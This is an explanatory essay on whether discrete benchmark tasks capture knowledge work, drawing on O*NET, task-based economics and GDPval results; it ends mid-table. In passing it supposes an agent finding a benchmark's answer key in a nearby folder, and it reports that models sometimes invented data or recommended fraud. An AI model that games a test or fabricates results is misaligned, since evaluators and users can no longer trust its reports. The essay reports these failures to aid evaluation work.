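# Task-based and open-ended evaluation of AI: do discrete tasks capture knowledge work?

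## Tasks, jobs and two ways of testing AI

Task-based evaluation means giving an AI system separate, well-specified pieces of work and scoring the results. Open-ended evaluation leaves at least one of the goal, the route to it, or the standard of success unspecified beforehand. Researchers and AI companies use both methods to estimate how much paid office work AI systems can do. Most of the evidence so far is task-based, and it usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets people compare systems.

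### One analysis, posed twice

A benchmark author would turn a quarterly sales analysis into a task roughly like this. The system receives two spreadsheets of orders, one per quarter, with a price list and a table of exchange rates. It must write a one-page memo, with one chart, reporting net revenue by region, excluding returns, and the change since the previous quarter. The author already has an answer key with the correct figures, and the task ends when the system submits the memo.

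In a company, the same analysis might begin with a message from the sales director, who wants to know before Thursday how the quarter went. The message has no file attached and doesn't mention returns or regions. The northern office changed its ordering system in August, and six weeks of its orders are missing from the database. Someone in finance knows where they are, and also knows that finance and sales totals never agree because the two departments book returns in different months. The analyst picks one convention for returns, writes the memo and sends it. On Friday finance corrects the northern figures, and after reading the memo the director wants a new version with customers split by size.

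The arithmetic is nearly identical in the two versions. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work, distinguishes two properties that account for much of the difference between them. Openness is how much the worker must find out before and while acting, including which files matter, who holds them and what the rules are. Persistence is how long the worker stays responsible, which may be until delivery or until other people have responded and later events have played out. In the survey's running example, which is similar to this one, a system has to keep a business report up to date until someone approves it, and a revision arrives in a workbook that the original request didn't mention.

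Both properties are distinct from difficulty. As Xu and colleagues point out, answering a question can take harder reasoning than submitting a form for approval, even though the answer is finished once delivered and the form still needs to be approved. So a benchmark author could make the first version of the sales analysis much harder, by adding currencies and using messier spreadsheets, without making it any more like the second.

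### The basic terms

Knowledge work is paid work whose material and product are mainly information, such as analysis, design, law or software. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, taken from the management writers Drucker and Davenport. Execution work means carrying out work whose goal someone else has set, as distinct from deciding what should be done. The sales analysis is execution work in both versions because the director set the goal, whereas deciding whether to close the northern office would not be. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because an analyst who chooses how to count returns also decides part of what the director's question means.

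In AI testing, a task is a bounded piece of work with a stated goal, given inputs and a recognisable end. The benchmark version fits this definition exactly, but the company version only loosely. The deliverable is the file or other product that the worker hands over at the end, in this case the memo. The same analysis can end in a bare number or in a memo that a colleague can review. The form matters because, as Hua and colleagues observe, a reviewer cannot verify an accurate figure that arrives without its source.

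Workers rarely have only one task at a time. A job bundle is the set of tasks, relationships and responsibilities that one worker holds together. For the analyst, it includes this memo, last quarter's memo, the dashboard that broke on Monday, and a good working relationship with a colleague in finance. Hua and colleagues make the related point that each occupation combines many tasks with different criteria of competence. Being good at some of these tasks is weak evidence of being good at the rest.

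AI evaluations increasingly test agents, which are AI models that act through tools over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that makes plans, adapts when outcomes are uncertain and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight". The scaffold (many sources say "harness") is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools together with the code that connects them to the model. In the sales analysis, the scaffold lets the model open the spreadsheet, run a calculation, see the error message and try again. A score therefore describes the model and scaffold together, and the same model may well do worse in a poorer scaffold.

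Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers had to justify tests of traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces its original formulation to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955 and applies it to AI. Mathematical reasoning, for example, cannot be measured directly, as height can. If several benchmarks are meant to measure it, their scores should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they do with scores for other abilities.

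*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of how validity fails. Suppose a benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The people who wrote the exam chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not predict performance on large numbers, where language models struggle. A benchmark for the sales analysis would have the same flaw if every spreadsheet in it were complete. A perfect score would be almost no evidence of how well a system would do a job in which tracking down the missing orders takes up most of the week.

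Bean and colleagues also had 29 expert reviewers code 445 benchmark papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to check how often benchmark authors attend to such things. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used artificially constructed ones at least in part. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Some of these judgements are uncertain, because agreement was moderate where two reviewers coded the same paper (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also covers papers only up to 2024, before most of the benchmarks built specifically to represent professional work, so it is better read as a description of the habits researchers brought to those newer tests than as a verdict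 on the tests.

### O\*NET, the catalogue behind many of the tests

Testing AI on work requires a list of the work people do. In the United States, the standard list is the Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), a public database that the Department of Labor sponsors. It replaced the printed *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the National Academies say first appeared in 1939, when millions of Americans were out of work. The dictionary was originally meant to help match people with vacancies.

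O\*NET recognises 1,016 occupational titles and holds data on 923 of them. Release 31.0 of its database contains 18,838 task statements, which are short descriptions of what people in an occupation do. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation. O\*NET's *Task Statements* classes a task as core if it has a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, and as supplemental if it falls short on either. A hierarchy of activities shared between occupations sits above the statements, ranging from more than 2,000 detailed activities to 41 general ones.

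The analyst in the example would probably count as a business intelligence analyst. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for *Business Intelligence Analysts*, under a code that the database has since replaced. The most important, rated 91 out of 100, is generating reports that summarise business or financial data for executives, managers and others, which corresponds to the sales memo in the example. The third, rated 80, is managing the "timely flow of business intelligence information to users". This is a standing duty rather than a task in the testing sense, because it has no given inputs and no recognisable end. Even the report-writing statement describes a kind of work that recurs, so a benchmark author has to invent or collect a specific instance of it, with its own files and intended reader.

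The database also covers much of what separated the two versions of the sales analysis, but outside the task statements. Under "work context", 36% of the responding analysts reported a lot of freedom to determine their tasks, priorities or goals, and another 55% reported some. Nearly all had face-to-face discussions at least weekly. My Next Move's *Business Intelligence Analysts*, the plain-language version of the entry for job seekers, lists "Tolerance for Ambiguity" as something the job needs. A benchmark author who works from the task statements alone will see that analysts produce reports but can easily miss the ambiguity they have to deal with.

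The task statements cover more than solitary desk work. Hua and colleagues sorted 12,464 of them, all from occupations that need medium to extensive preparation, into 18 kinds of activity. Analysis was the largest, with 1,732 statements, but 603 fell under coordination and 615 under representation, which means speaking or acting on someone's behalf. These counts don't measure how many hours or how much pay each activity accounts for. *The O\*NET content model*, a paper on the design of the database the statements come from, praises the database's scope and large samples of workers but finds significant gaps and duplication, and wording that is often vague.

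### Five levels of evaluation

Existing tests cover much of the range between the two versions of the sales analysis. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradient with five levels, and the sales analysis could appear at any of them.

1. Single-turn questions and answers. MMLU and GPQA, two well-known sets of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, belong here. The sales version would ask which of four formulas gives net revenue. Grading is trivial, but people rarely bring multiple-choice questions to an AI system.
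2. Open-ended chat, as in WildBench. The model might have to explain how to compare two quarters with different numbers of trading days. Answers can be richer, though the exchanges stay short.
3. Agent benchmarks that score only the outcome. In SWE-bench, agents fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests check the fix. The benchmark version of the sales analysis sits at this level. The score records whether the agent finished and nothing about how, and in the essay version of their paper Kapoor and colleagues note that project maintainers do not accept most of the SWE-bench solutions that pass.
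4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis. Evaluators also read the record of the agent's steps, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, does in its work on the length of tasks that agents can complete. In the sales case they might discover that the agent had found the answer key in a neighbouring folder. The tasks still come ready-made, inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside world.
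5. Open-world evaluations. An agent works on one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, and evaluators judge it largely by reading what it did. For the sales analysis this would mean access to the company's actual systems and to the colleague in finance.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the later levels become necessary as systems near the maximum score on the simpler ones. They have a stake in this because they run a project of open-world evaluations themselves, but they make only the modest claim that such tests should supplement benchmarks, not replace them. They argue that if a task is precise enough to score, a developer can also train a model to pass it, so a benchmark can overstate how well the model would do elsewhere. A benchmark can also understate a model's ability, because an agent that could do the work may fail when a website shows it a CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to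 keep automated visitors out.

The boundaries between the levels are loose, especially at the complex end. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional deliverables, closely resembles an open-world evaluation when human experts grade the results and an outcome-only benchmark when an AI model grades them, even though the tasks are the same. Kapoor and colleagues therefore classify an evaluation by its overall pattern across five criteria rather than by any single one.

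A test can be open in its goal, its environment or its scoring, and these vary separately. In the sales analysis, only the goal is open if the agent gets the same spreadsheets but is asked just how the quarter went. Only the environment is open if the agent gets the precise question about net revenue by region but can work freely in the company's live database. Only the scoring is open if the files and the question stay as the benchmark author wrote them but the sales director judges the memo without an answer key. An open goal removes the single right answer, an open environment makes the test hard to repeat, and open scoring takes up an expert's time.

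### What the dispute is about

Some people argue that AI systems can already do execution work because that work consists of bounded tasks and the systems now complete such tasks to a professional standard. People often accept or reject this argument as a whole, but its two claims and the inference from them each need a different kind of evidence.

Whether work comes as tasks is a question about organisations, and one could study it without any AI by watching analysts for a month. The messy version of the sales analysis may be only a string of small tasks that nobody wrote down: finding the missing orders, choosing a convention for returns, computing the totals and revising. Or the hard part may be noticing that the orders are missing, in which case a list of tasks drawn up afterwards leaves out the work needed to produce it.

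Benchmarks most directly measure whether AI systems complete those tasks. The results depend on the files supplied, the scaffold and the grader, and they change with every new model.

How much task completion shows about general capability is a question of construct validity. A system might pass every sales task in a set because it can analyse sales, or because its training included near-copies of those tasks, and the score would be the same. Someone can therefore accept that the analyst's work divides neatly into tasks, and that an AI system completes each one, and still doubt that it would cope with next quarter's tasks, when a different office changes its ordering system. Conversely, a system could be capable of handling the director's vague message and the call to finance even if such work never divides into tasks, but a benchmark with the files attached would not test this.

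## Does execution work arrive as separate tasks?

The argument that AI systems can already do execution work has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People do execution work as a series of discrete tasks.
2. Once someone has specified such a task, a worker can complete it in isolation from the rest of the job.
3. AI systems complete such tasks at professional quality.
4. So AI systems already do this work, or would if firms handed it to them.

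The first two premises are about how firms organise work, which economists and sociologists were studying long before language models existed. The conclusion also relies on an unlisted assumption that a job is the sum of its tasks.

### The case for separable tasks

A lot of office work does arrive as separate tasks. A manager who delegates something has to say what she wants and usually by when. Software teams keep queues of tickets, each describing a fault or a missing feature, and any free developer can pick up the next one. Hua and colleagues note that SWE-bench takes its tasks directly from such tickets. A company can outsource its invoice reconciliation to a firm in another country. Freelance contracts are perhaps the clearest case. The client writes a brief, someone who has never met the client's colleagues delivers a file, and the client pays. These markets show that people can do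 some knowledge work in isolation.

Economists have their own version of the idea, called the task approach. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) took a "machine's-eye" view of work as a series of tasks, such as performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of them a computer could do. They concluded that computers could do "routine" tasks, which a machine can perform by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line was routine, but reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque was not, because nobody could write down the rules for it. An update of this work, *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013), defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Under these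 definitions, a task can move from a person to a machine without the job title changing.

American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this picture well. Autor and colleagues found that routine work declined from the 1970s and that the decline was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Their model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose titles stayed the same. In *Automation*, a review of the later literature, Restrepo (2023) still finds the task model a compelling way to think about recent labour market trends.

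Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock applied the approach to language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), which rates the tasks in O\*NET by their "exposure" to such models. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) report in *Self-Building Benchmarks* that, by these ratings, language models alone could directly affect more than half the tasks in only 1.8% of US occupations, but the share rises to almost 50% with the extra software that developers will probably build around the models. Exposure is a much weaker property than premise 3 requires. A task counts as exposed if a model could reduce the time it takes, even if a person still has to do the rest. The ratings are also judgements about task descriptions, made without testing performance.

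Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler tried to replace such ratings with exams. Of 2,058 core O\*NET tasks in business, computing and management, they found only 149, or 7%, on which they could test a model with a practical exam using text alone and no tools. The figure is low mostly because the exam format excluded tasks that needed images or outside software, which agents can now use, so it is weak evidence that few tasks can stand alone.

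The original economic model is also less friendly to the argument than one might expect. Autor and colleagues wrote output as

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the nonroutine part matters. Computers and routine labour are added together, so either can replace the other. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result. Without any of it output is zero, however cheap computers become, and each hour of it becomes more valuable as computers do more of the routine work. Economists can therefore list tasks separately without believing that the tasks are independent of one another in production.

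### Why firms put tasks into jobs

Firms employ people in jobs instead of buying each task from whoever does it most cheaply. The economist Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, argues that they do so because some bundles of tasks are expensive to separate. He calls these bundles strong, and those that are cheap to separate weak. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, in which AI can either assist with one task or do it alone while a human does the other. If the bundle is weak, AI takes over its task and the job narrows, but if it is strong, AI improves the work and the human still sells the whole service. Two occupations with identical lists of AI-ready tasks could therefore fare differently.

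When a firm splits tasks between workers, each person who receives work has to reconstruct what came before, according to a model of how job boundaries form in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026). Keeping the tasks together wastes money, because a job's wage reflects its most expert task and the firm pays that wage for the easy parts too. Firms draw the boundary where these two losses balance. In the sales analysis from the previous section, someone who only computes the totals has to find out which convention for returns the analyst chose, and why. If explaining this takes longer than the calculation, the analyst may as well compute the totals too.

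Unpredictable demand has a similar effect. Silicon Continent gives the example of a customer who calls about a routine bug but turns out to have a much harder problem with the account. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu visited a customer-service company in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. The company still needed human agents to notice what customers left unsaid and to avoid the kind of exchange that ends up on social media. A senior manager there thought that separating these calls from routine ones would mean too much switching between AI and people. This is one manager's opinion, and no switching would be needed if the AI could handle the delicate calls too.

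Some tasks belong together because doing one improves the other. In Garicano's example, a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking with the patient and reviewing the clinical record. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, an experiment with chest X-rays, partly supports him. Without AI, radiologists benefited most from clinical history in cases where it was most valuable. When they also saw an AI prediction, the pattern reversed. So context does help, but a person who has it may not keep using it once AI is involved.

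Tasks also stay together because clients and regulators want someone to answer for the whole result, and when several contributors work on it, it can be hard to tell whose part went wrong. An accountant, for example, signs the audit that a bank relies on and can be held legally liable for it. An AI system might prepare a flawless audit file but be unable to sign it. That limit comes from institutions and would remain however capable the system became, so it is a reason to doubt that AI can do the accountant's job but hardly a reason to doubt that it can do the analysis.

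Garicano supports the distinction with employment figures. A 2013 study estimated a 94% probability that accountants and auditors would be automated, yet the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects that their employment will grow 5% through 2034, while that of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks will fall 6%. The contrast is suggestive, but both figures are projections, and the two occupations differ in many ways besides how tightly their tasks are bundled.

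### When one weak task spoils the rest

Even where a firm can separate tasks, their value may depend on how well the others go. Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his name for this from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. His formula for expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

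Here n is the number of tasks, k is capital (with α setting how much it contributes), and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone performs perfectly. The important part is that the q's are multiplied together. Each q is the share of its maximum value that the product is expected to keep after a worker performs one task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product completely, or a certainty of reducing its value by 5%.

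Suppose a report needs ten tasks, and a system scores 0.95 on nine of them and 0.2 on the tenth. Its average is 0.875, which would look respectable on a benchmark. But if the scores multiply, the report keeps only about 13% of its value. Raising the tenth score to 0.95 brings that to about 60%, a far larger gain than improving the other nine could produce. A buyer can therefore learn little from an average over tasks without also knowing which tasks the others depend on.

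The quality of separate tasks does not always multiply in this way. A wrong revenue figure can make the sales memo worthless, but an ugly chart makes it only slightly worse. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre copywriters cannot replace one good one. Cheap AI weakens this assumption, because a system can write twenty drafts, and a client who can recognise a good draft needs only one of them to be good. The assumption still holds where recognising a good draft takes as much expertise as writing one.

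*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In an invented example, an analyst divides her day equally between two tasks. The quality of each task equals the share of the day she gives it, and the product's value is the two qualities multiplied together, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.4, which is worse than hers, she can give the whole day to the other, and the product is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

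Comparing AI with a professional one task at a time can therefore understate how useful the AI is or overstate how replaceable the professional is. In this case, the machine was worth using even though it fell short of professional quality, and using it made the analyst's remaining work more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure indices, which add up task-level risks, overstate displacement when tasks complement each other. Their result is theoretical, but *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) reports compatible evidence from job advertisements, in which employers asked for more detailed skills after automation.

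### Tasks that people discover by doing them

Bundling and multiplication still assume a list of tasks, and studies of workplaces raise doubts about that list. Hua and colleagues draw on Lucy Suchman's research, which found that people use a plan as one resource but respond to the materials and circumstances in front of them, so the plan does not determine what they do. Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation teams on ships, found that what each member knew and could do depended on their position in the team and the instruments before them. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that an occupation partly defines the problems it handles. Two people may compile the same table of figures, one as the last step of an analysis and the other as a check in an audit, and their colleagues will judge the tables by different standards.

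In the sales analysis, for example, nobody could have assigned the analyst the task of recovering the missing northern orders before she noticed the gap. The phrase "once someone has specified" in the argument's second premise therefore refers to a good deal of work, often including much of the analysis.

Simon Willison's blog quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who suspects that most people would deny that their own job could be automated by automating a set of well-defined tasks, but would find this plausible for jobs they understand less well. Knowing little about other people's work probably does make it look simpler. But people also have an interest in thinking that their own work is too subtle to divide into tasks, so their denial is weak evidence that it can't be divided.

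Narayanan's main example is radiology, where the workforce is growing even though, as far as he can tell, nobody has identified a task at which humans beat AI. Whether there is such a task depends on what counts as a task. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, developers often train radiology models on unambiguous, well-taken images, and one radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as haemorrhages. AI may well be better than radiologists at classifying clear images, but it is still an open question whether it is better at reading whatever images arrive on a given morning.

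The workplace studies weaken the claim that success on tasks someone else has specified is enough to show that a system can do the work. They don't show that AI can't discover tasks itself. An agent with access to the company's database could notice the gap in the northern orders, perhaps sooner than a tired analyst would. The studies also don't establish how much of an ordinary working week goes into such discoveries, which may take only minutes in a payroll run.

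### Redesigning the work around AI

The best reply to these objections is that firms can change the form of the work, so a machine need not reproduce everything a person did. Autor and colleagues observe that cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions without verifying signatures or making polite conversation. They also cite Herbert Simon's 1960 observation that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. For example, a company that finds its sales analysis too messy for AI could require every office to record returns in the same way, which would reduce the mess without any improvement in the AI.

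*Upstairs, Downstairs*, by Autor, Levy and Murnane, found that introducing cheque imaging at a large bank affected jobs differently in two departments. Downstairs, in deposit processing, computers took over core tasks and the remaining jobs became more specialised. Upstairs, in the department that handled exceptions, the technology led the bank to combine tasks into broader jobs. The same managers oversaw both departments. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs*, an account of the same case, stresses how much management decided, at least in the short run, how the remaining tasks were grouped into jobs.

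Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, offer a more general theory of such redesign. They criticise standard task models for treating tasks as independent and ignoring the order in which people do them. In their model, a firm makes something in a fixed sequence of steps and can assign several neighbouring steps to AI as one "chain", and a human checks only the output of the chain's last step. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, the data scientist checks only the report, not the intermediate results.

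The amount of checking then stays the same however many steps the chain has. Adding a step lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds, because errors can build up from one step to the next, but it requires no extra review. Giving the step to a person breaks the chain and adds a checkpoint. A firm may therefore assign AI a step that a human would do better, because AI is already doing the steps on either side. Dependence between tasks speeds up the automation of human work in this case, although it protects that work in others.

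The available data fit the model. Demirer and colleagues combined records of AI use from Anthropic's Economic Index with the order of steps in documented business processes, and found that AI-executed steps occur in consecutive blocks far more often than expected by chance. When they compared similar steps across workflows, AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. They repeated the analysis on O\*NET occupations, but O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they used a language model to generate it. The documented processes are better evidence, although they cover only operational work.

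Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a report takes the same effort whether AI wrote only the report or also ran the analysis behind it. But in the sales analysis, a reviewer who sees only the finished memo has no reason to suspect that six weeks of orders are missing. To find out, she would have to go back to the data, and checking would then take more effort the longer the chain was.

Reorganisation also takes time. Demirer and colleagues assume that firms can redraw job boundaries only in the long run. Gans finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, so that operating it doesn't require the job-holder's context. When operating the machine does require that context, automation can widen the job. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, a history of AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) find that automatic switching of telephone calls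 was at first profitable only in larger markets, because the operators' work interacted with so much of the rest of the business.

AI may also change too quickly for firms to settle on a new arrangement. One reader made this objection at EIG, the think tank that published an essay by Gans on AI and jobs, and predicted that firms would not reorganise fast enough to keep up. If so, the gap between benchmark scores and what firms get from AI will widen.

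### A forty-hour example

Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. The time saved depends heavily on what that 10% involves. Suppose a 40-hour week consists of ten four-hour tasks, and AI takes nine of them. If nobody needs to check its work, the week shrinks to the 4 hours of the tenth task, a tenfold gain.

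If checking takes 20% of the time that AI replaced, it adds 7.2 hours, and the week takes 11.2 hours. The gain is then about 3.6 times, even though the AI completes the same nine tasks. More generally, if checking takes a share c of the replaced time, the week takes 4 + 36c hours and the gain is 40 ÷ (4 + 36c).

| Assumption | Hours left | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 4.0 | 10 times |
| Checking takes 20% of the replaced time | 11.2 | 3.6 times |
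| Checking takes 50% of the replaced time | 22.0 | 1.8 times |
| Checking takes 20%, and the tenth task doubles to 8 hours | 15.2 | 2.6 times |
| One 48-minute check covers all nine tasks | 4.8 | 8.3 times |

The gain falls steeply at first. If checking takes only a ninth of the replaced time, it adds 4 hours and halves the gain. The tenth task might take twice as long if the worker used to learn what she needed for it while doing the other nine, and now has to learn it by reading. The last row shows the most favourable case of Demirer and colleagues' chain, in which the nine tasks run in sequence, the AI makes no mistakes that need repair, and checking the final output is enough.

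These figures are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the arithmetic. They leave out the time someone spends specifying the nine tasks and correcting failures. They also don't show what happens to the worker once AI does 90% of the original tasks. Gans points out that the remaining work might grow to fill the week if lower prices bring in more customers, or the firm might need fewer people.

### Which work fits

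The premises fit best where the inputs are complete or easy to fetch, a person can check the result much faster than produce it, and a mistake doesn't affect other work. Reconciling ledgers often meets these conditions, as does fixing a well-described software fault when automated tests can confirm the fix. So does much of travel agents' former work, such as searching for flights and issuing tickets. Silicon Continent reports that US travel-agent employment is more than 60% below its dot-com peak, while average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano attributes this to machines taking over the weak part of the bundle of tasks, which left the remaining agents with planning and personal service. Average pay might also have risen because the lowest-paid agents left.

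Separate tasks are a poor fit for work that changes as people learn more about it, or work whose result someone must take responsibility for. Audits and complaints about complicated accounts are examples. In another example, which Garicano takes from construction, an electrician and a plumber need the same wall on the same day, and the contract does not say who goes first. Somebody has to decide, and the others have to accept the decision.

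*Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a July talk in which Garicano said that only a few percent of jobs consist of clean, verifiable tasks. He expects most careers to lie in a "messy middle" of strong bundles, and a double-digit share of work to rest on authority and relationships. These shares are his forecast, and work that rests on authority is largely outside the scope of this section, since deciding what an organisation should do is not execution work. But execution work also involves small decisions of the same kind. The analyst's totals fit the premises almost perfectly, but her choice of a convention for returns fits them less well because finance and sales both have to work with it.

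## Choosing the work to be tested: GDPval and occupational coverage

Even when a job divides into tasks, nobody can test all of them. O\*NET lists more than 18,000 task statements, each covering many real pieces of work, and a benchmark that needs expert graders can include only a few hundred. The choice of tasks determines which workers, and which parts of their work, a score describes. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional deliverables, makes this choice unusually explicit by starting from the whole US economy and narrowing it down in steps.

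### From GDP to 1,320 tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations for *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, which gave them 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. Total wages are average pay multiplied by the number of workers, so the method favours large occupations as well as well-paid ones.

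To decide which occupations were mostly digital, GDPval used GPT-4o, a language model, to label each occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not. GDPval then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and kept an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. An occupation could therefore qualify even if 40% of its work happened away from a computer, and GDPval doesn't test that work.

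Professionals from these occupations then wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable based on something the expert had produced at work. OpenAI's models screened the submissions and flagged any that seemed to need only five minutes of work. An average of five human reviewers then examined each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and the paper's scores come from this open set. Half of the open tasks take a professional five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

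One of the reviewers had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete the task with the context provided. To meet this requirement, the quarterly sales memo task would have had to either include the missing northern orders or leave out the northern office. Either change makes the test fairer, but it also removes the need to search for the orders.

Patwardhan and colleagues claim that GDPval covers most of the broad categories of work activity O\*NET records for the 44 occupations. The open tasks involve 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 more specific tasks the team counted.

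### Expert graders and the launch results

Graders from the relevant occupation read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per model on each task. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's deliverables sometimes named Grok and Claude's often used the first person.

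When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Human experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. The paper's cost analysis uses a win rate of 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o, from the year before. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so part of Claude's lead reflects how much graders cared about looks. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures are now mainly useful as a baseline.

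### Newer scores on the same tasks

Human grading is slow and expensive, and the most frequently updated scores come from a different procedure run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company runs models on OpenAI's tasks in its own scaffold, with web access and a command line, and compares their deliverables with one another instead of with a professional's. It turns the results into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

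On 26 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the three are indistinguishable. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. By the usual Elo formula, a 266-point lead means Claude Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with that model. The rating doesn't show how often Claude would match a professional. Human work did anchor the previous version's scale, however, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki entry on systems-analysis.ru.

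The ratings also don't come from OpenAI's panel of experts. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the first version of GDPval-AA used an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge. The v2.1 leaderboard describes blind pairwise comparisons without naming the judge. OpenAI's experimental automated judge agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

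A better model doesn't always get a higher rating. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, although it beat Sol on two other tests of business work. Astra used 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Astra probably scored lower because it stops sooner and leaves its deliverables less polished. If so, the rating partly measures how long a model keeps working by default.

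### Why deliverables lost

The graders at launch explained their choices in writing, and Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the explanations. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions. Gemini's and Grok's answers often lacked a promised file or didn't use the reference data. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

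Some of these faults were easy to fix. Black squares had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The team wrote a general prompt that told the model to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The launch scores therefore understated what GPT-5 could do with slightly better instructions.

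Other experts then rated how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. In 23% of ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and thought the model's version was better. A little under half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures made up nearly 2% of everything it produced. A win-or-tie rate counts each of these failures as one loss, the same as a deliverable that lost because of an untidy slide.

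### Time and cost

A professional needed 404 minutes on average for one of the open tasks, by the experts' own estimates, and GPT-5 was 90 times faster. But someone has to check the result, which took graders 109 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore calculated the expected time for an expert who tries the model once, reviews the deliverable, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough:

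expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional needs without AI. For GPT-5 this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. The last column of the table shows what happens if the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

| Model | Win rate | Speed gain without review | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
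|---|---|---|---|---|
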